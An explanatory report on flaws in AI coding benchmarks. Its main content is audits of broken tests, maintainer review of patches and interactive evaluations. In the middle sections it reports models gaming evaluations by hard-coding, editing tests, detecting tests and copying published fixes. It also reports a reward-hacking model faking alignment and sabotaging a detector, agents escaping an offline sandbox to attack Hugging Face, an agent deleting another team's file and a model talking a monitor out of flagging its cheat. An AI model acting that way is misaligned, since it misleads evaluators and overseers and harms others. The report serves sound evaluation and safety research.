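The problem of weak tests extends to formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that a program meets a specification. The specification states precisely which inputs are allowed and which outputs are right. If it is too loose, a wrong program can still meet it. For example, a specification for sorting that only requires the output to be in ascending order would accept an empty list as the sorted version of [3, 1, 2].

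*VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests in VERINA, a benchmark in which models write programs and specifications in the language Lean. A good specification should reject wrong outputs, but even a flawed specification can reject obviously wrong ones. VeriScale therefore has a language model write faulty programs that satisfy other models' flawed specifications. It runs these programs and keeps the outputs that the flawed specifications accept but that differ from the reference solution's.

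One of the faulty sorting programs reverses the list. It gives the right answer for [0, −1, −2, −3, −4], so a test suite also needs lists that aren't in descending order.

The stronger benchmark averages 370 input–output pairs per task, up from 6, and 1,114 wrong outputs, up from 13. GPT-5.5's score fell from 96.83% to 86.24% on programs and from 68.78% to 44.44% on specifications. The original tests had overstated its performance on both, by more than twice as many percentage points on specifications as on programs.

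VERINA has an advantage over SWE-bench here because each task includes a formal statement of the allowed inputs, which VeriScale can use to discard inputs that a correct program doesn't have to handle. However, treating every output that differs from the reference as wrong is only safe when each input has a single correct output. If a task allows several for the same input, the new tests could penalise a correct specification.

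### Correct programs that fail

OpenAI looked for false failures in the other half of its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found that 59.4% of these tasks were extremely difficult or impossible, even for the best model or a human, because of flaws in the tests or description.

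The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a particular implementation. One issue was a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of code, to read Python's type hints. The human developers put part of their solution in a new function called get_annotation, and the tests import that function by name. The name doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem in another way fails with an import error.

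In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, a SymPy pull request fixed three issues with nthroot_mod, a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, a missing root at zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

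The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, which were ones o3 often failed. That is 82 flawed tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The other 362 may also have flaws. Their tests can't be rejecting most correct solutions, because o3 solved these tasks reliably, but they may accept wrong ones. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tests were flawed.

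These flaws matter most when scores are high. If no model could pass the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was already 80.9%. Further gains could then come from memorized details, such as the name edit_only in the Django task, without any improvement in fixing bugs.

### The flaws in SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro's lists of requirements and function names should have prevented many of these false failures. But OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in July 2026, after auditing the 731 public tasks. By then, the best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

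OpenAI first ran an automated filter over the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Software agents then investigated each flagged task in its repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

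The audit found four main kinds of flaw:

- Over-strict tests demand details of the implementation that the task doesn't specify.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests check and that a programmer couldn't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions call for one space and the hidden test expects two.

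The tests can also contain bugs. In one task from Flipt, a tool for turning software features on and off, the tests require the statement "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" to be false, so a model that correctly implements "is not one of" fails them.

The agents and engineers disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The engineers considered these the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Both groups looked only at the 286 flagged tasks, so neither total includes flaws that the filter missed.

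### What a score of 80.3% implies

A score of 80.3% means that a model passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed some broken ones:

| | If 200 tasks are broken | If 249 tasks are broken |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Score for passing every sound task and no broken ones | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Fewest broken tasks passed at a score of 80.3% | 56 | 105 |
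| Tasks whose main flaw is low-coverage tests | 30 | 69 |
| Fewest passes on tasks with other flaws | 26 | 36 |
| Possible score on the sound tasks | 73–100% | 70–100% |

Low-coverage tests can explain some of the model's passes on broken tasks, because they are too easy to pass. But even if the model passed every task with low-coverage tests, it must also have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks with over-strict tests, missing requirements or misleading prompts.

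This doesn't prove that the model had memorised solutions. A task can be broken by OpenAI's definition and still be solvable, and a model may guess the expected name or format from the surrounding code. It may also reproduce the gold patch from memory or copy a solution. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models had taken solutions from the projects' commit history.

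The last row of the table matters most when comparing models, because a score of 80.3% could come from a model that solves about 70% of the sound tasks or from one that solves nearly all of them.

### Different audits, different counts

Other audits of the same 731 tasks have produced very different totals. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a revision that started from 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and changed 102 of them. It changed 75 of those because the tests enforced details the task didn't specify, such as exact text or ordering. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 tasks, leaving 642 in the benchmark.

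The defects in V2 also include instructions that make a task easier by giving away part of the solution, so the larger number doesn't mean that two-thirds of the original tasks were impossible or unfair. A team repairing a benchmark also has reason to fix small defects, whereas OpenAI wanted to know how many tasks gave misleading results.

Estimates of false passes differ even more. Yu and colleagues ran SWE-ABS on 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, and their new tests rejected at least one previously passing patch on 97 of them. OpenAI's reviewers named low coverage as the main flaw in fewer than one task in ten. SWE-ABS counts a task if a single patch from any of 13 agents fails the new tests, even if the original tests work well for the other patches. Yu and colleagues also chose only tasks that at least one agent had passed, and they checked for unfair new tests by hand only on SWE-bench Verified.

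DeepSWE uses tasks written from scratch, which avoids tests that developers wrote for another purpose, but the task descriptions can still be incomplete. *TestJack* (2026) searched DeepSWE's 113 tasks for requirements that the prompt doesn't state and that most of the models with passing solutions had ignored. It found at least one in 29 tasks (25.7%).

One task involves a log display that can scroll automatically. The prompt can be read in two ways, which give the same result when scrolling is on. The official tests check the initial state only with scrolling on. *TestJack* generated a test with scrolling off. The reference solution passed it, but every model solution that the audit examined failed.

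The official tests had accepted all these solutions, so no model had lost a point because of the ambiguity. Adding the new test to the benchmark would penalise every model that had chosen the other reading. Before adding a test that separates the reference solution from the rest, a benchmark's maintainers need to check whether the prompt supports it. If it doesn't, they can clarify the prompt or leave the test out.

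### Would maintainers accept the patches?

Even a fair and thorough test suite checks only what a program does. A project's maintainers also want readable code that follows the project's conventions. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how much difference this makes. It recruited four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest.

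The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the main analysis used only the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, and gave a reason. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also had them review 47 of the gold patches, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

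After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when automated tests did. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in the maintainers' decisions.

The gap includes more than false passes. Some rejections were for patches that didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which the tests should ideally have caught. Others were for poor code quality, which SWE-bench was not designed to measure. GPT-5 did much worse on quality than the Claude models, so developers who care about readable code might rank the models differently from the benchmark.

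The maintainers were asking for more than finishing touches. METR repeated the analysis with a lower bar, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the gold patches met this standard, but the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The human baseline of 68% comes from 47 patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and METR's confidence intervals don't account for this. If the true baseline were 55%, the model with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted score of 62%. If it were 81%, the score would be 42%. Some maintainers may also have recognised the gold patches, which are already part of their projects. That would make the human baseline too high and the models look worse than they should.

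The gap was 43 points for pytest, 23 for Sphinx and 18 for scikit-learn. Pytest and Sphinx each had only one reviewer, so the differences could reflect the reviewers as much as the projects.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check, it had them review 31 failing patches for 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected valid work on only one task. This result may still be consistent with OpenAI's finding that about 16% of the benchmark has serious flaws, because one in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 19% and METR didn't choose the patches at random. A flawed task also doesn't always produce a false failure, because a model's patch may be wrong anyway.

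If model developers were increasingly optimising for the tests and neglecting usable code, the gap between test results and maintainers' judgements should grow over time. METR found weak evidence of this: adjusted scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly when maintainers judged the code than when tests did. However, the standard error is 5.5 points, and the difference is no longer significant when METR includes only the models that were the best available at their release. The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, so we can't tell from it whether the gap has widened or narrowed since.

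The comparison was also stricter than normal development because each model had only one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments on a patch and revises it. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and doesn't interpret the results as evidence of a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

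## Models that game the tests instead of solving the task

Suppose a model has to repair a function that calculates the wrong sales tax, and one test expects a tax of $8 on a $100 purchase. There are three main kinds of reward hacking it could use:

- **Fitting the visible tests:** it writes code that returns 8 for a price of 100 and is still wrong for other prices.
- **Altering the tests:** it changes the test or the recorded result so that the faulty function counts as a pass.
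- **Looking up the fix:** it finds the correction that the project's developers published and copies it.

Writing code just to fit the tests, or altering the tests, leaves the user with broken code. A copied fix usually works, and copying one may be a sensible way to save time in ordinary programming. In a benchmark, copying makes the score misleading because a new bug in private code has no published fix to copy. Looking up a fix differs from contamination because the model finds the answer during the test instead of remembering it from training.

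Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of this behaviour. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code, although they rejected such strategies when asked about them.

### Tasks that no honest program can pass

Normal benchmark results don't distinguish passes obtained by cheating from honest ones. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks whose tests contradict the description. One task is to count the numbers in a range that meet certain conditions. The correct count for one range is 2, but the altered test requires 3. A model that passes must have ignored the description, so its pass rate is its cheating rate, and the ideal score is 0%.

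The researchers altered 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench in two ways. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that contradicts it. For the SWE-bench tasks, they checked that neither the gold patch nor the unchanged code passed.

The models could read and edit the tests, and had up to ten tries. They were told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the two conflicted. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%.

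On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including code that detected which test was running.

Changes to the instructions had a large effect in some settings:

| Change | GPT-5's cheating rate | Another model's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instead of loose instructions, LiveCodeBench tasks | 92% → 1% | o3: over 85% → 33% |
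| Strict instead of loose instructions, SWE-bench tasks | 66% → 54% | Claude Opus 4.1: 55% → 50% |
| Option to hand the task to a person, SWE-bench tasks | 54% → 9% | o3: 49% → 12% |

*Conflicting versions of the tasks.*

The loosest instructions asked the model to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible because the two conflicted. A model that chose the tests may have resolved that conflict badly. This explanation doesn't apply under the strict instructions, which told the model to stop. The option to hand over the task reduced test gaming much less in Claude Opus 4.1 than in the OpenAI models.

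*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Strict rules against cheating reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to.

Restricting access to the tests had a more predictable effect. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, almost no model passed the impossible tasks, but the models also did worse on the original benchmark. Letting them read but not edit the tests restored their normal performance. Read-only access prevented models from editing the tests, which was the method Claude Opus 4.1 used most, but they could still write code to fit the tests they had read.

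*ImpossibleBench* measures what models do when they can't succeed honestly, so its cheating rates don't predict how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. Shetty and Jain (2025) criticise it for this reason. They found that models also exploited the evaluation on GSO, a set of realistic code-optimization tasks that can be solved honestly.

### Looking up the published fix

In June 2026 the company Cursor published Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study of how often models working on SWE-bench Pro copy the developers' published fixes. An automated reviewer read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting, without knowing which had passed. It found that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts. In 57% of all attempts the model found the fix on the public web, and in 9% in the copy of the project's history supplied with the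 task.

Cursor then removed the history and blocked web access, except for downloads from approved software registries. It did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages:

| Benchmark and model | Open environment | Closed environment |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro: Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro: Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual: Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
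| SWE-bench Multilingual: Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual: GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual: GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual: Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

A model that copies a fix might have been able to solve the task without it. Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro, or about 55% of all the tasks. If it couldn't solve any of those tasks itself, its score would have fallen by about 55 points without access to the fixes. The score fell by 14.1 points, so the model probably solved about three-quarters of those tasks anyway.

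An earlier analysis by the company Datacurve fits this reading. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports that Datacurve found Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 reading the fix from the supplied history in more than 12% of the SWE-bench Pro attempts it reviewed. Yet in Cursor's tests, Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point when the environment was closed.

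Even the 14.1 points reflect more than missing skill, because closing the web also removes documentation that a programmer would normally use. Access to the original fix also helps a model pass the over-strict tests in SWE-bench Pro. However, a model that remembers a fix from training keeps that advantage in a closed environment.

The models compare differently in the closed environment. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 in the open environment, but only 6.0 points higher in the closed one. Composer 2.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 in the open environment, but lower than all three in the closed one.

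Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Composer 2.5, which competes with the other models, and recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. However, Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the study harder to dismiss as an attack on competitors.

The size of the effect also depends on the set-up. Jain notes that models tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping. Cursor used copies of the SWE-bench environments from before the benchmark's maintainers corrected them by removing the later project history.

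### Searching for an answer that isn't there

Removing the fix may not stop a model from looking for it. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) ran nine models three times on each of 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui blocked the network, removed all later versions of the code and gave the models read-only access to files.

The tasks were new in that they didn't come from an existing public benchmark, but the projects are public, so a model could still remember a fix from training. Gui counted it as cheating when a model searched for later code, for deleted data in the version-control system, or for a copy of the answer elsewhere on the machine. Remembering a fix or routinely browsing a project's history didn't count.

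Nearly every model made such attempts. They usually began by trying to solve the problem honestly and started searching when they got stuck. Attempts were rare on the easier problems, and more models tended to make them on the hardest ones.

Some of the searches may have been innocent. Gui's most serious category includes looking through installed software and its package records, but one of the 20 tasks was to correct a package's dependencies, and a programmer might well check what is installed to do that. The models also couldn't edit code or test a fix, so they had fewer legitimate options when they got stuck.

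Other evidence on persistence is mixed. The software company Superconductor blocked access to project history and GitHub in its own benchmark and reran the agents. Only two agents, both from Cursor, tried to get more history after finding it missing.

The link with difficulty also depends on the type of cheating. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. *Truthgate* (2026) examined 360 attempts at impossible tasks and found cheating in 55. Half of the cheats had happened by the model's fourth turn, and 16 were in its first version of the code, before it had run any test. A series of failed tests did not predict cheating better than chance.

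These findings are compatible with Gui's, because a model that has read a contradictory test can easily fit its code to that test, whereas searching for a published fix is more useful when the model is stuck. There is also some evidence that difficulty matters more broadly. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions.

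Gui believes that models picked up the habit of searching for answers from training environments that accidentally contained them. Training would then have rewarded the search, particularly on hard problems where honest attempts were rarely rewarded. The records of the 20 tasks don't show where the models learned to do this.

Some training environments do leak solutions. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes a method for training agents on several kinds of task, reports that during early training its models retrieved fixes from project history and copied code from leftover files. The developers then removed these sources. But a model might also search widely because it has learned from human programmers to look for existing solutions, and because its instructions encourage persistence.

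Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training two copies of the same model on the same tasks, one in environments that leak the answers and one in environments that don't. They would then count how often each copy searches for answers on new tasks where none are available. If only the copy trained in the leaky environments searches often, that would support Gui's view. Similar rates would suggest a more general cause.

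The experiment would need several kinds of model, because the same training can affect them differently. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained models on examples of cheating at coding problems, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized the cheating to other problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

### How much current models differ

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests that includes a measure of reward hacking. For 20 models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives further results:

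| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The small differences among the top models are uncertain. With the margin of error, Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate is between 1.2% and 7.8%, so it may not cheat more than GPT-6.2 Sol. The gap between the top models and the bottom two is far too large to be chance. Cheating rates also differ widely among models from the same company, which suggests that a developer's choices can change the rate a great deal.

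The scenarios cover more than gaming a coding test. In one, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using. The rates therefore describe a general tendency to take forbidden shortcuts and don't measure how many points of a SWE-bench score are false. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

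Cheating rates on other coding benchmarks can be much lower. *OWE-Bench* (2026), which covers long engineering tasks, found attempts to cheat in 38 of 2,912 runs by 14 models, or 1.3%. Removing the points these attempts earned did not change any model's rank. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a model judge labelled only 17 of 2,300 passing attempts as reward hacking. A high rate on one benchmark is therefore a reason to check scores on others, but not to discount them all by the same amount.

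### When test-gaming spreads

Learning to cheat on coding tests may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) tested this by giving a model information about ways to cheat, then training it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own models. As expected, the model learned to cheat.

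The researchers then tested the model in situations unrelated to those tests. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with people who had harmful goals, and sometimes sabotaged its work. When asked to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it deliberately weakened the tool in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

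Preventing the cheating avoided the other misbehaviour, and more varied safety training also helped. The most surprising remedy was "inoculation prompting", in which researchers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on more than 99% of attempts, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers believe that a model normally learns to associate cheating with being a badly behaved system, and that permission to cheat breaks this association.

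The experiment shows that test-gaming can spread in this way, but not how often it does in normal development, because the researchers supplied the cheating methods. Inoculation prompting left the coding scores just as unreliable. In separate experiments, Anthropic found it hard to predict which prompts would work well, and longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

Cheating can spread between agents without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents could see teammates' submissions. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing any submissions. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no submissions to copy, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had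 seen an empty record.

### Closed environments and transcript review

A closed environment is the most effective defence against models looking up the fix. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple restrictions reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, without lowering the models' success on the tasks. On *OWE-Bench*, the grader uses its own clean copy of the code and tests, and no observed tampering attempt raised a score.

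It is hard to find every place where an answer could be. The Maco-RL developers had to remove installed copies of the projects and duplicate folders as well as the version history. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a version of the benchmark with the history hidden and GitHub blocked, and warns that these fixes may be incomplete. A capable agent may also escape its test environment. Faisal reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

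A closed environment also can't prevent a model from writing code that fits only the tests it can see. Reviewers can look for this in the transcript, the record of everything the model wrote and did, and automated reviewers are often good at finding it. METR (2025) compared several on a large set of transcripts, and the best gave a transcript with reward hacking a higher suspicion score than one without it about 96% of the time. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, found that model judges worked well in clear cases and that additional hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

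Cheating is harder for automated reviewers to detect in large repositories. On *ImpossibleBench*, they caught 86% to 89% of the cheats in the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% in the SWE-bench tasks. One task was to replace outdated option names in Django, and the altered test still expected an outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code to match the test and said this kept the program compatible with older versions, and the reviewer accepted that explanation.

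A reviewer that catches half of all cheats will report a rate of 5% when the true rate is 10%. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore treats its figures as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar warning about its review of past evaluations, which found agents looking up solutions on SWE-bench Verified.

The reviewer also needs a complete record, not just the submitted patch. *Truthgate* describes edits that left no trace in the final files and appeared only in a log that the agent couldn't alter.

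Combining closed environments with transcript review can probably keep copied fixes from deciding which model ranks first. These measures are less reliable against code written to fit the tests, because writing it requires no outside information and the result can look like a reasonable design choice. To guard against such code, evaluators also need thorough final tests that the model can't read or edit.

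## Coding with a user who reveals requirements over time

People often begin with a short request and add details once they see the first version of the code. A model that handles complete descriptions well may still fail to account for something the user said three messages ago. Researchers test this by turning static tasks into conversations. Scores often fall, though not necessarily because of overfitting.

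### Turning a static task into a conversation

One task used by Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-INTERACT*, is to add a function called parse_duration to the web browser qutebrowser. The function converts text to milliseconds, so "60" becomes 60,000 and "1m1s" becomes 61,000. It must return −1 for negative numbers and fractions. A static benchmark states all of this in the prompt. An interactive version works in three steps:

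1. The evaluator withholds most of the description. The model might only learn that the user wants to parse durations.
2. A user simulator, which has the full description, answers questions and comments on the code. It might look at the first version and point out that fractions should return −1.
3. When the conversation ends, the grader runs the original tests on the final code.

Because the tests stay the same, the evaluator can compare the two scores task by task. The comparison is only fair if the simulator passes on every requirement the tests check. If it never mentions fractions, a model that rounds "60.4s" to the nearest second will fail because of that omission.

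Early interactive benchmarks changed less. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) adapted MBPP, a collection of database queries and a collection of terminal commands so that a model could run its code, read the output and try again. It had no user and specified each task fully from the start, so it mainly tested whether models could learn from error messages. *MINT* (2023) added a simulated user. At each turn the model could run code or propose a solution. The user said whether a solution was right and, in some settings, also gave advice in ordinary language.

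### Four kinds of feedback

Pan and colleagues, whose method replaces a full problem with a one-sentence summary, tested 10 models on three sets of Python tasks. APPS and LiveCodeBench contain contest-style problems, and in ClassEval the model completes a group of related functions. The simulated user gave one of four kinds of feedback:

- **Sentence:** one sentence about what is wrong.
- **Paragraph:** a longer critique.
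- **Code feedback:** the faulty lines, with suggested replacements.
- **Rephrasing:** a new version of the short request with more details, but no comment on the code.

The average share of tests passed was:

| | APPS | LiveCodeBench | ClassEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full description, one attempt | 33.5% | 69.9% | 71.4% |
| Short description, no user | 3.4% | 27.4% | 48.3% |
| Sentence | 27.1% | 61.1% | 64.2% |
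| Paragraph | 38.1% | 65.5% | 67.9% |
| Code feedback | 42.8% | 63.1% | 75.9% |
| Rephrasing | 28.9% | 18.3% | 69.3% |

In the "no user" setting, each model criticised and revised its own work for five rounds. The low scores there confirm that the summaries left out information the models needed.

Code feedback raised the average scores for APPS and ClassEval above the static scores, and paragraph feedback did the same for APPS. Interaction can therefore make a task easier, even when most of the description is missing. The simulated user could consult a correct solution, which real users rarely have. The model also had up to five attempts, compared with one in the static setting, and the conversation stopped as soon as an attempt passed every test.

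Pan and colleagues were more interested in whether the models kept their order. They measured the distance between two rankings of n models as

distance = Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ| / (n²/2)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the ranks of model i in the two settings. Identical rankings have a distance of 0 and opposite rankings a distance of 1. Two unrelated rankings of ten models have an expected distance of 0.66. (Pan and colleagues give 0.73, because their calculation leaves out the chance that a model gets the same rank twice.)

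On LiveCodeBench, Llama-3.1-8B rose from eighth to fifth place with code feedback, and Gemma-2-27B fell from fifth to eighth. The changes for all ten models add up to 12 places out of a possible 50, so the distance between the static and interactive rankings is 12/50 = 0.24. Pan and colleagues report distances between 0.22 and 0.35 for code feedback on the three datasets, and describe the agreement between the two rankings as relatively weak.

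That description seems too strong. In the LiveCodeBench example, the ordinary rank correlation is about 0.84, and the two models that swapped places had nearly equal interactive scores, 64.7% and 62.0%, with a standard error of 2.6 points each. The strongest models stayed near the top with most kinds of feedback, and most of the changes in rank were lower down. On ClassEval, a model called Reka fell from 67% to about 11% with three kinds of feedback but only to 60% with the fourth. This drop, one of the largest, may reflect a formatting problem rather than skill.

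Another result suggests that contamination can affect interactive tests too. Rephrasing worked much better on APPS and ClassEval than on LiveCodeBench, whose problems were too recent to be in most of the models' training data. Pan and colleagues suggest that a model can sometimes recognise a popular problem from the rephrased request and recall the rest. LiveCodeBench problems may also be harder to fit into one short request.

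### The same repository tasks with and without a conversation

For SWE-INTERACT, Raghavendra and colleagues adapted 25 tasks from each of SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE and SWE Atlas. The SWE Atlas tasks involve refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does. The researchers picked tasks with many separate requirements because these suit a long conversation.

The simulated user can run search commands in the agent's workspace to see what has changed, but it can't edit files or run tests. Its persona is an experienced developer who writes short messages, starts with a vague request and adds exact requirements one at a time.

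In one task, the agent has to extend a networking library so that a single connection can carry several streams of data. The user accepts the agent's plan but wants the function that starts a session to also return an error value. After the first version, the user corrects the configuration settings, then the names of six counters, then the function that opens a stream, and finally asks for a missing function that returns a stream's number.

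The single-turn scores below come from one run per task. The multi-turn scores are averages over two runs, one with Claude Opus 4.7 playing the user and one with GPT-5.5.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change (points) | Increase in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | −24.0 | 3.2× |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | −23.3 | 3.9× |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | −12.0 | 3.0× |
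| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | −10.7 | 1.7× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | −2.5 | 3.3× |

The two strongest models lost about half their score. Treating the runs as independent, the 95% margin of error on the drop for Opus 4.8 is roughly

1.96 × √(0.507 × 0.493/75 + 0.267 × 0.733/150) ≈ 13 points,

so its drop is too large to be chance, and the same goes for GPT-5.5. The drops for Gemini and Kimi are about as large as their margins of error. Sonnet 4.6 lost so little that it may not have a real deficit, and with the multi-turn scores so close together, the order of the bottom three models is uncertain.

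Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the causes of 287 failures. About a third of the labels were plain technical bugs, and about another third were forgotten requirements, which the user had stated but the agent never implemented. Another 14% were misunderstandings or bad assumptions, and a smaller share were new changes that broke something that had worked.

The remaining 12% or so were requirements that the simulated user never mentioned, which is the benchmark's fault. A failure could have several labels, so more than 12% of failures may have this flaw. If 18% did, and every affected run would otherwise have succeeded, Opus 4.8 would score about 40%. This correction is generous because many of those runs had other faults too. The corrected score would still be 11 points below the single-turn result, but a gap of that size is within the margin of error.

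Kimi K2.6 failed differently from the other models because in most runs it submitted its work after the user's first correction, before the user could give the remaining requirements. A static test can't reveal this problem because the user sends no further messages after the initial prompt.

### How much depends on the simulated user

The researchers also tried a neutral user, with no persona, that hands over the requirements when the agent asks for them. In the example they print, this user puts the full specification for the networking task into its first message. Conversations with it were about half as long for most models. The table compares it with the demanding user described above, played by each of the two models:

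| Model | Neutral user | Demanding user (Opus 4.7) | Demanding user (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.3% | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.3% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.3% | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 13.3% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.3% | 20.0% | 17.6% |

Raghavendra and colleagues emphasise that the demanding user makes the tasks harder, but more surprisingly, scores also fell sharply with the neutral user, who shared the requirements readily. With the neutral user, Opus 4.8 fell from 50.7% in the single-turn setting to 29.3%, and GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 29.3%. These drops are about four-fifths as large as those with the demanding user played by Opus 4.7, so gradual disclosure may explain only a small part of the loss for these two models.

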